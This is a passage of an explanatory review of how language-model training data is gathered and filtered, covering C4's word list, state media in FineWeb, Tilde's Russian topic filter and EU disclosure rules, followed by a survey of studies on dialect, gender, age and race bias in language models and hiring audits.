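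Governments have set standards too. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", as Pan and Xu report. In the United States, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told federal agencies to apply two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must enforce them when they buy language models, according to the US Department of Energy (2026). The American rule covers the government's own purchases, while the Chinese one covers services offered to the public, but in both cases a government decides what counts as acceptable.

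Tests of even-handedness can show whether a model helps one side more than the other, but they are less useful for finding what censorship has removed, because someone must first think to ask about it. A model trained on no text about the Democracy Wall could pass such a test by giving equally empty answers to the wall's admirers and critics.

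## What web training data contains and how it is filtered, 2019 to 2026

Developers turned to the open web mainly because larger models needed more text. In 2018 OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a collection of books, and Google trained BERT on books and English Wikipedia. By 2020 such sources supplied about a fifth of the training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60 per cent of the mix, and pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22 per cent, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021).

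A developer who trains on Wikipedia knows roughly who wrote it and under what rules. Nobody could read the 570 gigabytes of Common Crawl text in GPT-3's corpus, so researchers began to audit the web corpora they could access.

### What Reddit users linked to

To train GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, treating those users as a rough substitute for editors. It excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive forums. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined this corpus in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The corpus lacked web addresses, so they looked for the same documents in OpenWebText, a public imitation that includes them, and found at least 2.3 million in both.

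At least 272,000 of these documents, or 12 per cent of those with a reliability rating, came from news sites that earlier researchers had rated as low or mixed in reliability. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of these documents on forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined, meaning it restricted access to them. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from the banned forum r/WhiteRights.

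These are minimum figures, because Gehman and colleagues could trace only the documents that appeared in both corpora. But they reflect where people shared a page, which is a weak indicator of its content. An ordinary news report about an election counts if a member of r/The_Donald linked to it.

The researchers also scored every document with Perspective API, software that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. About 4 per cent of GPT-2's training documents scored above 0.5. Unreliable news sites had a larger share of toxic pages than reliable ones, but the software would not flag a false article written in a calm tone.

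Gehman and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model by training GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, using non-toxic ones for one version and toxic ones for another. They also tried leaving the model unchanged but blocking any word on a list of swear words and slurs. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 attempts produced toxic text.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
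|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original, with listed words blocked | 27% | 43% | 81% |

All four versions started as the same model, so this is good evidence that text shapes models, the first link of the feedback loop. Cleaner text helped a lot but didn't solve the problem. Blocking words did little, since a model can produce insults without the blocked words.

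Books, like web pages, contain toxic text. GPT-1 produced toxic text without a prompt more readily than GPT-2 did, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that the books it was trained on were the reason. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports a similar result for the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and other sources. Leaving out the books, 7 per cent of the data, lowered toxic output by an average of 6.2 per cent across three measures. Leaving out the Common Crawl text, 27 per cent of the data, lowered it by only 2.1 per cent. But most of the drop for books came from one measure, on which the change was smaller than the margin of error.

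Removing books also made the models 1.3 per cent worse at recognising toxic text, and removing Common Crawl made them 1.9 per cent worse. This matters to anyone using a model to moderate a forum, because the model probably has to be trained on insults to recognise them.

### The word list behind C4

Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. They dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages to which a language detector gave less than a 99 per cent probability of being in English. They also dropped every page that contained any word from a list of about 400 "bad" words, the same list that Gehman and colleagues used to restrict GPT-2's output. The list began as a way to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. The filters cut the English text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156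 billion.

Dodge and colleagues found that the biggest single source of what was left was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. The corpus also contained 58,394 pages from US military websites, with about 34 million tokens, or 0.02 per cent of the text. Just over half of the pages in a sample were hosted in the United States. India hosted only 3.4 per cent as many as the United States, although tens of millions of people in India speak English. These figures are only a rough guide to who wrote the text, because a site can be hosted in a different country from its writers.

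Dodge and colleagues also looked for the source of a known bias. They put 294,000 questions to a model descended from one trained on C4. Each question made the model choose between people of two ethnicities, for instance on who was a bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. The model's bias matches the text, but Dodge and colleagues did not retrain the model on different text, and they say they have not shown a causal link.

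The word list removed about 30 million pages, which made up 8 per cent of the pages that had passed the other filters but 21 per cent of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by topic and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

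The list also removed some people's writing much more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with software that other researchers had trained on tweets and census data:

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list included a slur that some Black Americans use among themselves, and the filter could not distinguish friendly uses from hostile ones. The filter was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group. In a small sample the researchers read, 36 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "gay" and 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some of these pages discussed same-sex marriage.

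The word list explains only part of the shortage of African American English, which made up 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4. Without the list, its share would still have been about 0.11 per cent. Earlier filters may have removed more of it, people may write in dialect less on web pages than on Twitter, or the software used to identify the dialect may have missed it.

It is also hard to say whether the list strengthened or weakened a model's association between the word "lesbian" and pornography. Most of the removed pages about lesbians in that sample were offensive or sexual, so removing them could have weakened the association. But the list also removed ordinary writing about gay people's lives, which could have strengthened it. With less text about a group, a few unusual pages can have more influence on what a model learns, as Brunet's work on rare words showed for embeddings. Dodge and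 colleagues expect models to work worse on text by and about these groups, and they recommend against using such lists.

*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes another filter, based on a list that schools use to control internet access, which contains about 3.7 million adult sites and pages. A medical page with the word "sex" on it can pass this filter, but the list can also include whole sites where only some of the users' posts are sexual. A toxicity classifier can score each page separately, but Gehman and colleagues warn that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of African American English and of harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man". A developer who used one could therefore repeat C4's mistake.

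### Why a bigger crawl may not be more diverse

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that a larger crawl does not guarantee diversity, because some people's writing is lost at every stage before training. Some people have no internet access. Others leave a site after harassment, and the paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent them stayed up. Crawlers are less likely to find blogs with few links to them, such as those where older people write about age discrimination. Filters then remove some of what the crawlers did find.

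A 2016 survey they cite found that 67 per cent of Reddit's US users were men. If everyone posts equally often, men's share of a random sample of 1,000 posts will usually be within 3 percentage points of 67 per cent, and their share of a sample of a million will usually be within about 0.1 points. The larger sample measures Reddit more precisely, but it is no closer to the share of men in the population, which is about half.

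Bender and colleagues go further and say that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in US and British web text than among the public. Their figures on who writes online make this plausible but do not prove it, since a man under 30 may hold none of these views. Their argument also does not show that a smaller corpus would be fairer, and the books GPT-1 was trained on suggest it might not be.

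They recommend spending more on choosing and documenting text, and deciding what to include instead of collecting everything and removing the worst. This would help represent groups that write little online. It would also make developers more responsible for political choices, because they would have to decide how much of each group's writing to include.

### Counting state media by web address

Propaganda often contains no offensive words, so a word list or toxicity score is unlikely to catch it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for it by publisher instead. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, came out in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. It covers every kind of state media, from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC to government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

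They built it in four steps:

1. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts state and public media companies into seven types according to their funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged three of the types into "controlled" and four into "independent".
2. A language model suggested web addresses for the outlets. The researchers checked them by hand and ended up with 1,183.
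3. They extracted every page with a matching address from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training corpora made from Common Crawl. FineWeb covers English from 2013 to mid-2025, and FineWeb-2 covers other languages up to mid-2024.
4. They kept countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000.

Matching by web address works in any language, and anyone can check the results. But it classifies publishers rather than articles, so the dataset includes an article about honey from Azerbaijan's state news agency and one about Manchester United from a Qatari newspaper. Such articles can still serve a government's aims by attracting readers who then see the political ones. The method also misses state text on other publishers' sites, such as the scripted Chinese news that researchers have found in CulturaX, another web corpus. The total of 118 million counts a page again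 each time a later crawl collected it, and falls to 58 million if each address is counted once.

Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of all English pages. Multiplying out the percentages gives these approximate numbers of pages:

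| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| From controlled state media | 300,000 | 350,000 |
| From independent state media | 470,000 | 21,000 |

Controlled outlets' share of the corpus rose only slightly between 2013 and 2025, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of pages. The main change was that independent state media nearly disappeared.

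### Blocked crawlers and new labels

Most of the rise in the controlled share came in two jumps. In 2016 the share rose from 36 to 60 per cent between one crawl and the next, as the number of controlled pages more than doubled. Governments are unlikely to have doubled their output in a few weeks, so Common Crawl may have started collecting more pages from their sites.

Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers blocking crawlers. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in the site's robots.txt file, and many news publishers have done so. The researchers date this jump to late 2024, but it began earlier in their data. The controlled share was 70 per cent in the last crawl of 2023, 81 per cent in the first of 2024 and 93 per cent by mid-2025.

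They infer the cause from the page counts, which fell several-fold for independent outlets and much less for controlled ones. Comparing each outlet's robots.txt file with its page count would be a stronger test. The explanation is plausible, though, because a broadcaster that objects to AI companies using its journalism has a reason to block crawlers, while a government that wants to spread its message has a reason to let them in. Companies that buy licences to news archives may be able to replace some of the missing journalism, so their corpora could differ from FineWeb.

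Li and colleagues' figures also depend on how they labelled outlets. They applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. The agency runs Voice of America, Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia, so even a Voice of America article from 2013 is labelled controlled. The change affects about 9.2 million English pages, more than the 8.3 million from all of Russia's state media.

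As a check, they repeated the comparison with the 2022 labels. Under those labels, the controlled share rose from 33 to 82 per cent. The reclassification raises the 2025 figure, but the trend is clear under either set of labels.

### Languages with little text

In languages with few web pages, state media can make up a much larger part of what a model learns from. These are some of the figures for FineWeb-2:

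| Language | Total pages | From state media | Controlled outlets' share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

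About 30,000 pages make up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur text, while about 7 million Russian pages make up only 1 per cent of the Russian text. A government can therefore produce a large share of the text in a language with little text online by publishing relatively few pages. Public broadcasters can do the same for a language such as Māori, where their pages may be some of the best text available.

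The Uyghur figure does not show which government's view dominates. The 2025 labels put Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, in the same category as Chinese state outlets. Radio Free Asia has a Uyghur service, and its account of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, would be very different from theirs. Many of the Uyghur pages also came from unlabeled outlets.

Governments may differ greatly in how much they publish, even in a widely used language. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from government-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets and found 215,984 from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. A program extracted factual statements from the articles and sorted them into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained statements only from Russian outlets. A Russian outlet wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia in 2014, while a Ukrainian one wrote that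 Russia had annexed it. The comparison leaves out the many private and foreign news sites in the same crawls, so it doesn't show that a model's training data would contain only Russian accounts.

### Asking who owns a disputed territory

The page counts show what a model could learn from, but Li and colleagues did not train models on these articles. They tested retrieval by giving the model state media articles to read and then asking which country a disputed territory belongs to. Their 720 questions covered 251 territories, and they asked about each one in the languages of the countries that claim it. For example, they could ask about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

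In one version of the test, the system retrieved articles only from the country associated with the question's language. In another, it searched the state media of all the countries involved. The researchers also compared articles in English, which governments aim mostly at foreigners, with articles in local languages. They tested the models GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1.

One of their measures takes Wikipedia's answer as the standard and checks whether a model agrees with it more often in the language of the country that controls the territory. If C is the rate of agreement in that language and N is the average rate in the other claimants' languages, then

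gap = (C − N) / N

If a model agrees with Wikipedia 80 per cent of the time in the controlling country's language and 40 per cent in the others, the gap is 100 per cent. If the agreement rate is the same in every language, the gap is zero.

The gap was largest when the system answered questions in each language using English-language state media from the corresponding country. It exceeded 100 per cent for Llama and Command-R. So a Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker could get different answers about the same territory, each based on their own government's articles. The English articles may be more one-sided than those for readers at home, or English text may influence the models more. Li and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

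Searching all sides' media made every model's answers more consistent between languages, but it gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia for questions in English. Overall, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, raised it in 2 and made little difference in the other 6. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8 tests.

Li and colleagues measure factual accuracy by agreement with Wikipedia, which gives Wikipedia an unfair advantage because the system is reading the source of the correct answers. The gap between languages is more convincing evidence because it shows that the answers change with the articles. However, the test used models from 2024 and a collection containing only state media, whereas an ordinary web search would usually find other sources too.

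### Removing Russian text by topic

In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that the Latvian company Tilde tried to remove propaganda from the corpus before training TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. They say that Russian state-controlled media pollute the web, and therefore language models, with falsehoods.

They first removed sites on blacklists of propaganda domains, including ones that European authorities had banned. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered by topic. Operators can also use such blacklists to keep sites out of a chatbot's searches.

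Tilde filtered the Russian documents using Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Words such as "tank", "brigade" and "front" might form one group and "flour", "oven" and "butter" another, without anyone naming the topics beforehand. Tilde sorted the documents into 200 clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents.

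The filter can catch propaganda on sites that no blacklist covers, but it may also remove work by the Russian state's critics because it does not distinguish between writers' positions. An article that praises the invasion of Ukraine and one by an exiled Russian journalist who condemns it will share many words, so both could end up in a deleted cluster. So could a historian's account of Stalin's deportations or a gay Russian's memoir. The Russian state also restricts much of this writing.

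The risk resembles the one with C4's word list, except that Tilde removed these subjects deliberately and only in Russian. The model could still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Latvian or English text, but it is unclear how well that knowledge carries over when someone asks in Russian. Bergmanis and colleagues compared TildeOpen with similar models on five benchmarks covering grammar, reading comprehension, reasoning and exam knowledge. These results provide little evidence about whether the filter made TildeOpen's answers about the war more accurate. Training one model with the deleted clusters and another without them would test this directly but would be expensive at this size.

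Deleting documents by outlet and by the claims they make, rather than by topic, would keep more of the critics' writing. It would also take much more work, and someone would have to decide which claims count as propaganda. Filtering by topic avoids judging each claim but removes legitimate writing on the same subjects.

### What European law makes developers disclose

Bergmanis and colleagues chose to publish their filter, as Google did with the filter for C4. Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required every company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to do so for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what each summary must include.

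| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the others |
| Pages from its own crawlers | The top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of text, with a shorter list for small companies |
| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and whether this is text, images or something else |
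| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which models produced it |

The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models are still in force, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

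A researcher can learn from a summary that a developer used a particular dataset, but not how much of it went into the training mix. The Commission left out the exact proportions to protect trade secrets. The size ranges are also so wide that Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens fall into the same one as a corpus of 2 billion tokens.

The list of domain names has a bigger gap because it covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who uses it can name it and link to it without listing any of its sites. The developer would not have to mention the pro-Russian Pravda network, for example, even though researchers have found the network's pages in Common Crawl. For a developer's own crawl of 2 million domains, the list would contain the 200,000 that supplied the most text, so a propaganda site with a few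 hundred short articles could easily be left out.

The template requires little detail about filters. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but most propaganda is legal, and so is most of what C4's list and Tilde's topic filter removed. Developers who use only part of a large public dataset must also describe in general terms how they chose that part, but a single sentence about quality could meet this requirement.

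The mandatory sections also leave out documents that a chatbot retrieves when someone asks a question. The Commission acknowledges that these documents may strongly affect the answers, but the Act's wording refers only to training. Researchers who want to count the state media in a corpus, or find out whose writing a filter removed, still need the text itself. Li and colleagues had the text of FineWeb, and Dodge and colleagues had the text of C4, because the developers had published either the corpus or the code to recreate it.

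## Stereotypes in large language models, 2023 to 2026

Filters leave some stereotyped text in the training data, so developers also rely on post-training to discourage offensive answers. By 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, this worked well on explicit tests, which ask a model directly about a group. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time when a question gave too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough.

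An implicit test examines a model's associations or decisions rather than its stated opinion of a group. For example, researchers can change only the name on a job application and compare the model's decisions. Psychologists use such tests because people who support equality may still treat groups differently. The word "implicit" refers to the method and does not mean that the model has an unconscious mind.

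### The same tweet in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translations of them into Standardised American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a sentence that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They found similar results with tweets that differed in content as well as dialect.

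The adjectives came from surveys that have asked Americans about ethnic groups since 1933. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 was asked directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". Its strongest associations with speakers of the dialect included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "loud". Across the models, associations with the dialect were closest to the answers Americans gave in 1933, but were more negative than the answers in any of the surveys.

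The dialect also affected judgements about jobs and crime. The models matched speakers of African American English more with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and less with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when it was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in Standardised American English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers of Standardised American English.

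These percentages are good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's judgement, but they do not predict real verdicts, because no court decides cases this way. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against unusual writing could not explain the results.

To see what post-training had changed, they compared GPT-3 (2020) with GPT-3.5 (2022), which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. They rated how favourable each model's top five adjectives were, from −2 to 2:

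| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

GPT-3.5 was much more positive when asked about the group, but the small change for the dialect could easily be due to chance. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback. Still, the pattern makes sense if the people giving feedback recognise open racism more easily than prejudice against a dialect. Hofmann and colleagues note that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. They suspect the prejudice comes from web text, including parodies of Black speech, but they did not retrain a model without such text.

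### Word lists and workshops

Bai and colleagues tested eight post-trained models in spring 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. Their word association test gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is

(share of the "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the "boy" words that fit the stereotype) − 1

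In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects. Of the seven it labelled "girl", five were arts or humanities, and of the seven it labelled "boy", five were sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Sorting that ignored the stereotype would score about zero, and sorting that always followed it would score 1. GPT-4 scored 1 in another example, where it labelled eight pleasant words "white" and eight unpleasant words "black".

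A model can score 1 even if the association is weak. The prompt offers no "neither" option, so a model that finds "white" only slightly more suitable for each pleasant word could still choose it every time. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and English uses "black" for gloomy things unrelated to race. The bias was smaller when the labels were African and European names. But the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, so the colour words cannot explain the overall result.

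In the second test, the models made decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then tended to recommend Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. Given a Black and a white job candidate, it tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. Across the eight models, the bias in decisions was weaker than in the word lists, and it did not always disadvantage the minority. For example, the models favoured gay candidates.

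GPT-4 showed much less bias when it was asked about one person at a time than when it had to divide science and humanities between a woman and a man. When asked about a female student alone, it recommended science in 91 per cent of cases and humanities in 100 per cent.

Bai and colleagues also found that a one-point rise in GPT-4's word association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced its decision. The link would be stronger evidence if GPT-4 had done the tasks in separate conversations.

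### Age on the web, in people's guesses and in ChatGPT

In a 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues found that women look younger online than the US census would suggest. The study combines evidence about web content, its users and a chatbot.

Most of the nearly 1.4 million images came from Google and IMDb. Most of the Google images came from the searches in Guilbeault's 2024 study of gender, for which paid workers had also sorted the faces into seven age groups. In searches that did not specify a sex, women were about a third of an age group younger than men on average. Make-up might cause people to misjudge women's ages, so the researchers also used dated photographs of celebrities whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These photographs are a poor guide to the workforce, though they may accurately show which people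 the film industry makes famous.

The comparison with the census is coarse because the census figures gave men's and women's ages for only five broad industries, so the researchers grouped 867 occupations into those industries. Women in production and services were older than men in every year from 2019 to 2023, but in Google's images the men were older. This is fairly good evidence of distortion, but it doesn't show how inaccurate the images of any one occupation are. The researchers also gave each occupation equal weight, while the census counts workers, which could explain part of the difference. The age gap in the images was larger for higher-status jobs, but status accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

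Most of the nine language models were older, and they included word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe. In GPT-2 Large, the model the study examines most closely, categories closer to sentences about men also tended to be closer to sentences about old age, with a correlation of 0.87. GPT-4 showed the pattern too. Since most of the nine had no post-training, the result is better evidence about the text they learned from than about modern chatbots.

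The evidence about users comes from a November 2023 experiment with 459 Americans. One group searched Google Images for occupations, uploaded a picture for each and estimated the average age of people in that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, before estimating the ages. Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed 1.75 years younger, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years older. The paper also reports a gap of 5.46 years between people who uploaded pictures of women and those who uploaded pictures of men, but this is more than twice the sum of the other two figures, so the comparisons with the control group seem more reliable.

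The participants chose their own pictures, which makes the cause harder to identify. Someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may pick a picture of a young woman and then guess a low age. The control group showed such a belief, guessing ages about 2.2 years lower for jobs they associated with women. In the group that searched for occupations, the gap was 0.84 years wider, which is a better estimate of the search's effect. The control group also preferred to hire younger people for jobs they associated with women. The search cannot have caused this preference, because they had not seen the pictures.

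Guilbeault suggests in Walsh's article that such beliefs could become self-fulfilling. But this experiment, like the earlier image-search experiments, did not track what participants later wrote.

In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the résumés used one of 32 men's and women's names from an earlier hiring audit, *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024). On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them 0.9 years less experience.

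ChatGPT then scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised a man's score by 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over 30 years, this adds up to 1.2 points, which could decide who makes a shortlist if many applicants have similar scores. Young women, however, scored higher than young men.

Each résumé was a different document, so the scoring does not show that ChatGPT would rate the same résumé higher with a man's name. The older men's résumés may have described better careers. The study also does not show that the bias came from the images it measured. Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that it is nearly impossible to know exactly how models like ChatGPT pick up their biases, because companies keep their training methods secret.

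### Audits that favour women and Black applicants

An audit can avoid other differences between résumés by changing only the details that indicate race and sex. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues did this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the name, pronouns and similar clues to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, then rated the applicants from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

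The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The pattern remained in GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, when they gave it only the résumés, and when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found the same preferences in newer models. When prompts told the models not to discriminate, the differences between groups almost disappeared. Karvonen and Marks then added the name, location and culture of a real company. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted Black applicants for interview more often than white ones, by 6 to 9 per cent. The gap for Mistral Small, an open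 model, rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The models also favoured women, though usually by less.

Meta's description of itself included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have prompted the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gap stayed about the same size. They also tested applications without names, indicating race only through membership of a college alumni group, such as the one for Morehouse, a historically Black college. The models still favoured Black applicants.

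### Why the results point in opposite directions

These studies tested different models on different tasks:

| Study | Models tested | Task | Whom the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | Judge the writer of a tweet | Speakers of Standardised American English |
| Bai and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and others (spring 2024) | Give two people different roles | Mostly white people, and men for leadership and science |
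| Guilbeault and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (June 2024) | Score résumés it had written | Older men, but young women over young men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | GPT-4, Claude 3 and others (early 2024) | Rate one teacher at a time | Women and minorities |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others (2025) | Accept or reject one applicant at a time | Women and Black applicants |

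The age of the models cannot explain the disagreement, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet appear on both sides. The type of job cannot explain it either. A preference for women as teachers could itself be a stereotype, but the models also preferred women when Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, where the stereotype favours men.

The task explains more. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model rates everyone 3.0 before considering sex. It adds 0.2 for any woman, then adds another 0.1 if her job is stereotypically female or subtracts 0.1 if it is stereotypically male. If an employer asks about Julia and Ben separately for a management job, Julia gets 3.1 and Ben gets 3.0, so the audit finds a bias towards women. If the employer needs one of them for weddings and the other for management, the model compares two arrangements:

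| | Julia's rating | Ben's rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia leads weddings, Ben leads management | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Julia leads management, Ben leads weddings | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

Julia gets her general bonus of 0.2 in both arrangements, so only the stereotype affects the choice, and the model gives her the weddings. The same model can therefore favour women in a hiring audit and still give them stereotypical roles. Nobody has shown that real models combine the two effects in this way, but the findings need not contradict each other.

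Such a bonus may come from post-training. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of Gaebler and colleagues' audit, suggests that efforts to correct bias caused the preference for women and minorities. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, written by researchers who ran another résumé audit, also suggests that developers may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others. It adds that Black women and Black men fare differently, which an average for all Black applicants would hide.

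This explanation is plausible but untested in these audits, because none of them compared the same model before and after post-training. It would also need to explain why two earlier audits cited by Gaebler and colleagues found disparities in the opposite direction. Comparisons outside hiring suggest that post-training can reduce bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training produced sentences that favoured the "we" group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

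Post-training may work less well when race is unclear. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-trained models were less likely than models without post-training to represent race internally when a word such as "black" was ambiguous. They argue that this probably keeps the models' safeguards from activating, so post-training can increase implicit bias. This may help explain the results for word lists and perhaps for dialect. But indirect clues do not always disadvantage Black people, since the college names in Karvonen and Marks's test worked in their favour.

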